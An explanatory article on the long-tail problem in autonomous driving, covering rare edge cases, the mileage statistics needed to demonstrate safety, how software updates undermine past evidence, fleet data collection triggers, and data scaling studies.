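# The long-tail problem in autonomous driving and reliability through data coverage

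## What is the long-tail problem in autonomous driving?

The long-tail problem in autonomous driving is the difficulty of making a car safe in situations that are individually rare but so numerous that together they make up a share of driving too large to ignore. A car can learn ordinary traffic from examples because it repeats itself, but the rare situations cause trouble. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mentions a stop sign at which drivers must give way to crossing fighter jets, which he has seen on naval air stations. Most drivers will never meet either, but there are so many kinds of unusual situation that a large fleet keeps running into new ones.

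### Driverless cars and driver assistance

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, without human supervision. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a consultation paper from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), divides this work into four functions. Sensing gathers information, typically through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects and conditions in this data, such as a cyclist, a red light or roadworks. Planning chooses a route and a response to them. Control steers, brakes and accelerates. Engineers usually add a prediction step between perception and planning, in which the system estimates what other road users are about to do.

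When a self-driving car is about to turn left across oncoming traffic, its sensors might detect an object that the perception system classifies as a van 60 metres away. The prediction system estimates that the van will reach the junction in about four seconds. The planning system rejects the gap as too short, and the control system holds the brake until the van has passed. Neural networks, which are programs fitted to examples rather than built from hand-written rules, do much of this work. There are millions of examples of routine left turns to fit them to.

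Driver assistance is a different thing, though from the passenger seat the two can look alike. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which obliges companies to report crashes, takes its definitions from the levels of automation that the engineering body SAE drew up:

- At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully and continuously engaged.
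- At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 the car does all the driving in certain circumstances and needs nobody ready to take over.
- At Level 5 it does so everywhere.

The regulator counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. Most of the evidence on the long tail comes from driverless taxis, which operate at Level 4.

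This matters because the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to handle whatever the software cannot, such as the disco ball. Without a driver, the system needs its own response to every oddity, even if it only pulls over or calls for remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps when the system can't determine what to do.

The "certain circumstances" of Level 4 are the system's operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. When Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened in Las Vegas in September 2026, it began with the area around the main strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). A small domain reduces the number of rare situations a car has to handle, since a car that never leaves a few city districts never has to handle a mountain pass. Some rare situations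 remain, because unusual objects such as disco balls also turn up on the Las Vegas strip, probably more often than elsewhere.

### Rare situations add up

The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks driving situations by how often they occur. The curve starts high with the routine situations, drops steeply, and then stays close to zero across a very large number of rare ones. Some people call this a heavy tail.

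A hypothetical example shows why the tail matters. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Each kind is negligible on its own, but the car will meet one of them about every 100 miles. If a developer records 10 million miles of driving, about 37% of the kinds will, by chance, be missing from the record. A car that learns from that record will meet one of the missing kinds roughly every 270 miles.

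Coverage is the share of situations met in use that training or testing has included, weighted by how often they occur. The remainder, called the unseen mass, is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet in the data. In the invented example, the developer has covered nearly all driving as measured by miles, but a car would still meet a situation missing from the data within a day or two of taxi work.

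Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Koopman illustrates this with a sample of a million Powerball tickets, which might well include one $50,000 prize but would almost certainly not include the jackpot, the prize people buy tickets for. He calls a severe crash an inverse lottery win because it is very rare per mile but is the outcome that matters most.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng argue that people use the term "long tail" loosely and that the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter. In their view, the problem is that dangerous moments are rare and traffic scenes have a huge number of variables. Most driving is uneventful, so the data contains few informative examples, and each improvement in safety makes them scarcer. This account seems to complement Koopman's explanation of why odd situations keep arriving more than it contradicts it, because it explains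 why a system learns so little from the dangerous situations already in its data.

A single situation from the tail is usually called an edge case, but people disagree about what counts as one. The term commonly means something odd. Koopman's definition is more useful for engineering because it covers any situation that is missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it unusual. High-visibility vests are an edge case for a system whose training routes avoided roadworks. School buses may be one too, although Tech Brew reports that many people would not class Waymo's trouble with them that way, because school buses are common.

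Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by a driverless car, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. This definition is worth resisting because it would rule out failures in situations that the car's training covered well, and whether such failures happen is a question for evidence.

### How a situation can be missing from the data

The left turn can be compared with another of Koopman's examples, in which a person stands next to a stop sign with one hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross, and go. If the pole is loose, the person is a construction worker directing traffic, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow". The two images are nearly identical, but the right behaviour is quite different. A bright vest, nearby roadworks, or the foot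 of the pole resting on the road surface can be clues, but none is dependable. The roadworks, for instance, may be round a corner.

Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this particular arrangement of them. A new combination of familiar parts is one of three ways a situation can be missing from the training data.

The simplest reason a driving system fails in certain conditions is that nobody gathered data in them. If a developer records only on sunny days, rain is "out of distribution" for the resulting system, and nobody should expect the car to handle it well. Gaps can also occur between the conditions that the data covers. Koopman describes a system trained on plenty of dry roads and wet roads but no damp ones. It may arbitrarily treat a damp road as either dry or wet. A frozen or flooded road is so different from both that the system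 has nothing to extrapolate from. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The obvious remedy is to collect data by driving in the missing conditions.

A situation can also be missing from the data because it is rare, even if the data covers the conditions in which it occurs. For example, dry roads are occasionally slippery because of oil, sand or a spilled liquid. A developer could log dry roads for years without recording a car on an oil patch, and the gap would be hard to notice because dry roads would look thoroughly covered. Recording more miles helps fill such gaps, but slowly.

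Combinations are the hardest to cover by collecting data because there are so many of them. Thirty yes-or-no features of a scene can combine in more than a billion ways. Most of those combinations don't affect how one should drive, but nobody has a list of the ones that do. For example, a crossing guard's stop paddle means stay stopped when the guard holds it out, but not when it hangs loosely at the guard's side. Koopman also raises the case of a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it.

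These categories overlap slightly (a flash flood in a desert city could fit either of the first two), but the distinction is useful because extra driving on the same roads greatly reduces some gaps and barely affects others.

### The bet on data, and how it went

Coverage-based reliability means making a system dependable by training and testing it on enough of the situations it will meet. In the extreme version, which Olson compares to Pokémon, developers try to collect every edge case so that the car has already seen whatever happens next. He thinks this works badly because the tail is so long that there are always new situations. He points out that a 16-year-old fresh from driving school has seen very little but can still reason through something unfamiliar.

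Koopman agrees that developers will never catch every edge case. He asks instead whether they can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and that reaching it is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. That judgment depends heavily on what counts as enough, since driverless taxis already have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

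The industry expected to have driverless cars years ago. By 2015, according to Liu and Feng, several companies had announced that they would mass-produce them before 2020. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021, the same year that BMW, Intel and the camera maker Mobileye had just set for theirs (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). In December 2020 NHTSA found no vehicle with an automated driving system for sale in the United States, and only a limited ride service without safety drivers around Phoenix. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self-driving car" once suggested a family car and now means a taxi service. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise led that business at first, but GM suspended its operations in late 2023 and disbanded it in December 2024, which left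 Waymo well ahead. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles, a decade after the early predictions had failed to materialise (UN News, 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). Waymo's service reached 14 cities at the start of September, by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas followed within two weeks, but Waymo still had no permit for London, which it had scheduled for the same month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

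### The wider question

The long-tail problem raises the more general question of whether finite training data can make a capable system behave as intended in situations it was not trained on. This question applies to anything that learns from examples.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use, such as rain when the training data was all sunny. A proxy goal is an aim or cue that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. In Koopman's example, a system trained on fair-weather data may learn that anything yellow is a road sign, and then mistake a person in a yellow raincoat for one.

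Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues a proxy goal in situations that differ from training. For example, a car might learn to go when the cars around it go, because in training that nearly always coincided with a green light. It would then drive smoothly through a red light behind a funeral procession.

Driving is a good case to study because roads are an open world, where nobody can list in advance everything that will turn up. Koopman estimates that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on the problem, so lack of effort is not a plausible explanation for the remaining failures.

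The failures are also unusually public. NHTSA's order covers crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash if somebody is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an air bag goes off or a vehicle needs towing. Many lesser crashes go into a monthly report. Companies must also file safety recalls, which are formal notices of a safety defect and its remedy. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update.

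The agency publishes the crash reports, but a company may ask it to withhold the written narrative and the entry on whether the car was inside its operational design domain, the two fields that would reveal most about the long tail. On the web page that carries the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA also acknowledges that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The reports therefore give a count of crashes but no crash rate.

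## How many miles must a car drive to show that it is safe?

Even when a company discloses its mileage, a crash rate measured over a short distance depends mostly on luck. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without killing anyone. Human drivers in the United States average about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the cars would probably have killed no one even if they were several times more dangerous than human drivers.

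Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, compared the cars with three rates for US human drivers in 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### A test with no deaths

The simplest case is a car that kills nobody during the test. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of no death in that mile. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without a death is R^n.

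A car that is as safe as a human driver, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would have a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death and a 34% chance of driving 100 million. At 275 million miles, the chance falls to 5%. A tester who sees no deaths over that distance can claim with 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than a human driver's, because a more dangerous car would drive that far without a death less than 5% of the time.

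In general, the confidence C after n clean miles is C = 1 − R^n, and solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, this comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/F when F is tiny, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(R) is almost exactly −F. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, a car has to drive about three million miles without one. Carmakers use the same calculation for driver assistance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces it to ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken.

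If one person dies during the test, the test must be long enough that a car as dangerous as a human driver would have at most one death only 5% of the time. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, then e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74 and a distance of about 435 million miles, 160 million more than a test with no deaths requires. This distance is still slightly too short if the tester would have stopped at 275 million miles after a clean run and extends the test only because somebody died. A car as dangerous as a human driver then has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

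### Measuring the rate and beating humans

A test with no deaths gives an upper bound on the death rate, but estimating the rate itself requires counting deaths. A count of x deaths has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so an estimate within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

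Companies usually want to claim that their car is safer than a human. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

n = λ × (z / (H − λ))²,

where λ is the car's rate, H is the human rate and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The answer is about 5 billion miles. At that distance, though, the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, because random variation will put the number of deaths above the pass mark about half the time. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. Raising it to 80% means adding 0.842 to z, and the distance grows to just over 11 billion miles.

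The report gives these distances for injuries and crashes as well:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

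The distances shrink from left to right because the events become more common, and statistical strength depends on the number of events. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so evidence about crashes builds up about 174 times as fast as evidence about deaths.

For the same reason, the death rate of a very safe car is hard to measure. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would have to drive 88 billion miles to produce 96 deaths. Showing only that it is safer than a human driver takes far fewer miles, because the required distance falls steeply as the gap between the two death rates widens. By the formula above, showing a 5% improvement with 80% power takes 215 billion miles, while showing a halving of the death rate takes roughly 1.1 billion, though the approximation is poor when so few deaths are expected.

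All these distances are calculated as if the human fatality rate were a known constant. But the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and allowing for uncertainty about it would make the distances longer.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who has worked on this problem since the 1990s, replied that the RAND report is about what evidence could justify mass use, and 100,000 cars would already be mass use. Both points seem right. The calculation shows that test driving can't prove a low death rate before release, but a large fleet can gather the evidence afterwards, and Waymo's cars have now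 driven about 271 million miles with no human driver.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this difficulty long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and the equipment was usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

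They also considered a method that would need less testing, in which testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as testers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued exactly, the program would reach the required reliability after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

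Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer knows only that a system has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). The chance of another T failure-free hours is therefore 50%, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion already observed. By the same rule, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death, with no other evidence in its favour, has an even chance of a death within the next 275 million miles.

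They also explain that fixing bugs in ordinary software gives diminishing returns because frequent faults show up early, leaving a long tail of rare ones. In tests of one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

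At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is one death in about 3.7 million hours. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliability" as fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, so a car three times as safe as a human driver would qualify. That is still far less demanding than the standard for flight controls, and car fleets are much larger than any set of test computers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

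### Counting what the developer already knows

The calculations so far use only the car's driving record. Developers normally have other evidence, such as simulation results or a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for including this evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference.

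Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible death rate, known as the prior, and updates these probabilities as the car drives more miles. The result is a probability that the car is safe enough, whereas RAND's 95% means that a car worse than a human would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The prior is hard to choose because nobody can justify a complete curve of probabilities for death rates around one in 100 million miles. When the data contains few failures or none, the arbitrary parts of that curve can determine the result.

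In the conservative version, the assessor has to specify much less, and might state only 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the target, so that the car is 100 times safer than a human and no better. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, because a car that is only barely unacceptable takes the most clean miles to rule out. Let θ be the starting confidence, ε the target rate and p the human rate. The distance needed to become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human is then approximately

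n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

With θ at 10%, this gives 476 million clean miles. With θ at 50%, it gives about 273 million, close to RAND's figure, and with θ at 90%, it gives 69 million, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with θ at 95% needs no miles.

The reduction in miles comes entirely from the starting belief, and 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human is a strong belief to hold before the car has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify strong enough beliefs "remains an unsolved problem". They are most hopeful about backup systems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can check those by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a broken sensor but less convincing for the long tail, because a backup that stops the car is useful only if something recognises that the car should stop.

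A single death also eliminates the saving, because the paper's formula then gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. "At least 100 times safer" includes the possibility of a nearly perfect car, with as few as one death in 10^15 miles under the paper's assumptions. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so in the least favourable case a death is very strong evidence against the original belief.

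### Are the test miles like the future miles?

The RAND formula and the Bayesian one both assume that each mile is a random draw from the driving the car will do in future. Another engineer read off RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the miles must come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the miles driven by humans. Littlewood and Strigini had argued more generally in 1993 that testers could not convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for software.

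The formulas also assume that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. If a storm floods a city and the software can't recognise deep water, many cars may fail within the same hour. A hundred million miles driven before the flood would give no warning of this. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) accepts that independence and a constant failure rate may not hold, but says these assumptions can still give a useful approximation. The approximation is probably better for everyday minor collisions than for the rare events that matter most here.

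A safety assessment also depends on how detailed the operating records are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that approves or blocks the car's planned manoeuvres. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish between the two kinds of error. They find that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic assessments of unreliable software, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

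### What happens when the software or the city changes

Developers most often break the assumption that the car stays the same. In the 2025 mailing-list discussion, Koopman pointed out that every software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in the surroundings. Chambers went further and argued that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network voids all claims from past operation. He gave the example of the internet company Cloudflare, where a single faulty firewall rule caused a global outage in 2019.

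Formal guidance in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that test miles support a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version of the software. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation over at least two years for the most critical equipment, with detailed records of even minor changes.

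If this rule is applied strictly, the fleet of 100 cars could not complete the RAND test with weekly updates. It would drive 420,000 miles between updates, about 0.15% of the 275 million it needs. To finish within the week, the developer would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night.

The strict rule is surely too harsh for most updates, since correcting a street name on a map leaves the car much the same. Ignoring updates would be worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

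Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated what lies between these extremes. They take a car that has driven 69 million clean miles, with the same 90% starting belief as before, and then gets a new software version or moves to a new city. The number of further clean miles it needs depends on how confident the assessor is that the change did not make it less safe:

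- With complete confidence, the old miles count in full and the car needs no more.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more.

In the last case, the car needs more miles after the change than it needed in total before it. This is because the assessment of the original car started from a strong belief about its safety, while the assessment of the changed car starts only from a belief that it is probably no worse than the original.

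A longer spotless record in the old city can even weaken the case that the car will be safe in the new one. Past a certain point, the least favourable explanation for that record is that the old city was exceptionally easy for the car, and the new one may be harder.

Old evidence also has modest value in a later calculation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. In their example, an unchanged car goes from winter to summer in one city, and the share of difficult situations drops from 14% to 9%. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. A move from summer to winter would not allow even this reduction in testing, because the assessor would have no reason to think the new conditions were as easy.

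### Can developers avoid starting again?

The simplest reply is to pool the miles from all versions. This works if the updates don't raise the rate of serious failures, for example because a separate, unchanged safety system catches most of the dangerous mistakes. But the developer has to justify that assumption, and a record of steady improvement isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements, when control passes from the software to the human driver. They judged the models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety decisions. The latest update could raise the failure rate sharply, and the trend line would not show the increase until the next failure.

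Developers can also run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles a stored set of past driving situations. These tests are good at catching old faults that have come back. They can't reveal a new fault in a situation that nobody stored, so they are weakest in the long tail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* still calls for some road testing of each version.

A third approach uses leading indicators, frequent events that may give early warning of rare ones. Minor crashes are attractive because a large fleet can measure their rate within weeks. But the ratio of crashes to deaths comes from human driving and may not hold for driverless cars. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the parking-lot scrapes that people have and still, on rare occasions, fail to see a pedestrian. Disengagements are an even poorer indicator. Zhao and colleagues warn that as the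 software improves, the safety driver may trust it too much and step in more slowly, so fewer disengagements need not mean a safer car.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods proposed for reducing test miles. All had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

The most practical reply is to establish confidence in safety for one short period at a time. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that nobody can show in advance that a new airliner will be safe for its whole working life. Regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, while few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failures, the experience supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that applies this "bootstrapping"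 to driverless cars.

Expanding a fleet in stages is a sensible way to limit harm, but the early stages are a weak test of safety. The 100 cars in RAND's example would drive about 11 million miles in six months. Even if they were five times as deadly as human drivers, they would more likely than not kill nobody in that time, and the developer could then use that clean record to ask for a larger fleet.

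## How do developers find and collect rare driving situations?

A car's sensors produce far more data than a developer can store or learn from, and nearly all of it shows ordinary traffic. Developers therefore collect selectively, through a repeating process that engineers call a data loop. Suppose a car running driver-assistance software fails to slow for a sofa lying in its lane, and the driver brakes. The loop then goes as follows:

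1. While driving, the car keeps the last half-minute or so of sensor data in memory.
2. A trigger, which is a rule or model that watches for interesting events, detects that the driver has taken over.
3. The car uploads the recording from before and after that moment.
4. People or software label the sofa and the path the car should have taken.
5. Engineers retrain the neural networks on this clip and others like it.
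6. They test the new version on stored situations and in simulation.
7. They release it to the fleet, which drives on until it runs into something else.

Recorded drives reduce the human work needed for labelling. If a network is trained to predict where other cars will go, the recording provides the labels, because it shows where they went. Software that runs after the drive can also use the whole clip, so it can identify a blurry object from frames recorded two seconds later.

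### Triggers

The most direct trigger for saving data is a human takeover. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that save the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. Navigation accounted for 36% of the events, lane changes for 34% and obstacle avoidance for 22%. Many takeovers therefore have little to do with danger. A driver may step in because the car is about to miss a turn, for example. Drivers also intervene when the software is doing fine, or too late to show what it should have done.

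A second trigger is disagreement between the software and the driver. In this method, known as shadow mode, the software plans a path in the background while a person drives, and the car compares that path with what the person did. The software doesn't need to control the car, so a company can use shadow mode in any customer's car with suitable hardware. It produces many false alarms, since people stop for reasons unrelated to the road, such as picking up a friend.

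Hard braking and sharp swerves are even simpler to detect, because the car only has to compare its own motion with a threshold. This method flags near misses, but also potholes and impatient driving.

In the newest approach, an engineer types a description of a scene, and a model that relates images to text finds matching clips in old recordings. The Israeli supplier Mobileye has automated more of this process. According to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the company's Meteor system starts from a failure, such as an obstacle the car didn't detect, and hypothesizes a cause, for example that the car has trouble with low objects that blend into the road. It then searches for other scenes that would test the hypothesis and, if the weakness is real, selects examples for training. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. The announcement gives no figures for how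 much Meteor improves driving.

### Why most miles add little

Waymo researchers applied this kind of selection to 6,391,012 miles of recent logs in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Automated rules and models reduced these to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The final set was roughly one mile in every 3,100, or 0.03%. The exact share depends on the selection rules, but no reasonable change to them would include most of the driving.

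Ordinary driving data is still useful for learning skills such as lane keeping, but a car learns much less from the thousandth hour of it than from the first. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, including a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, sorted driving data into groups, estimated how quickly each group improved the car's scores, and kept adding data from whichever group helped most. This method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data.

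### Tesla's fleet and Waymo's

Tesla and Waymo rely on different sources of useful miles. Tesla uses cameras and a very large fleet of customers' cars. Roughly 4 million cars carry just one older version of its driving computer, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. If each drove 30 miles a day, together they would match Waymo's entire driverless mileage in less than three days. Waymo runs its own, much smaller fleet, which uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps of the places it serves.

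By late 2026 Waymo was well ahead in driverless service, with 271 million miles and about 15 cities. Tesla progressed slowly at first, then quickly. In August its Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that it had passed a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In one week that autumn, its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, though Waymo still drove seven times as many miles a week nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

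On 2 December Tesla said it had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised driving. Even if it doesn't, Waymo has driven about 27 times as far. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla said private buyers might receive the car by the end of the year, but they would not be able to use it yet (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

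This record counts against the view that the company with the most miles will succeed first. It can't show how much data volume matters, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo had a long head start in road testing, and its cars have lidar, so they may need fewer examples to learn to detect obstacles. Waymo and Tesla also chose different cities, different amounts of human backup and different levels of risk. And a customer's Tesla contributes only what its cameras can see and its triggers catch, so the fleet's size, in the millions of cars, overstates how much data reaches Tesla's training runs. A fair test would train the same model on small and large amounts of data from the same sensors.

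### What more data buys

Several research groups have run similar tests on a smaller scale. They look for a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data or computation used in training. Most fit a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. They often add a constant for error that more data doesn't remove.

These studies measure error in two ways. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. A closed-loop test is closer to real driving because the model drives in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next.

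The largest study is Waymo's. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. For a given computing budget C, they worked out the best size of model, N, and the best number of training examples, D:

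N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

With ten times the computing power, a developer should train a model about 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. These figures describe how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, not how fast driving improves. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. The researchers suggest that driving data contains so much straight-ahead travel that a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

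The prediction error fell as a power law of computing power, though adding a constant greatly improved the fit. Baniodeh and colleagues then tested the models in 30-second simulated drives. A run failed if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power grew, but they caution that their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a law. They chose the simulated scenes to be interesting and varied, which is encouraging. But they break down the results by type of road user, not by how rare the situation was, so the study doesn't show whether the gains extend to rare situations.

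It also includes a finding that favours small fleets. Models trained only on the movements of surrounding traffic could still predict the Waymo car's own path, and ten miles of observing other traffic were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. Waymo's own cars recorded all of these observations, so data from elsewhere may be less useful.

Other studies give a less cheerful picture of closed-loop driving. At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. If the error with 16 hours counts as 1, the error with h hours was about

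0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396).

At 8,192 hours, the curve gives an error of 0.58, nearly all of it from the constant term. A further 5% improvement would take about 273,000 more hours, and even unlimited data would cut the remaining error by only about 7%. This limit depends partly on the model, because a larger one reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. In closed-loop tests, the distance a car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. These tests covered only two simple motorway scenarios, so the result may not hold more generally.

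*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used 4 million clips, or about 30,000 hours of driving. Open-loop error fell as a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%. Closed-loop scores did not follow a power law, and safety gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

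### Do the gains reach rare scenes?

Zheng and colleagues also tested this more directly by increasing the share of clips showing two kinds of lane change and merge that their model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Doubling these clips cut the error in those situations by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them cut it by 23% to 33%. This required only a few hundred or a few thousand extra clips, whereas doubling the whole dataset would have required millions. These results are open-loop, but they are the best argument for triggers because they show that a small amount of the right data can improve a weak spot as much as a huge amount of general driving data.

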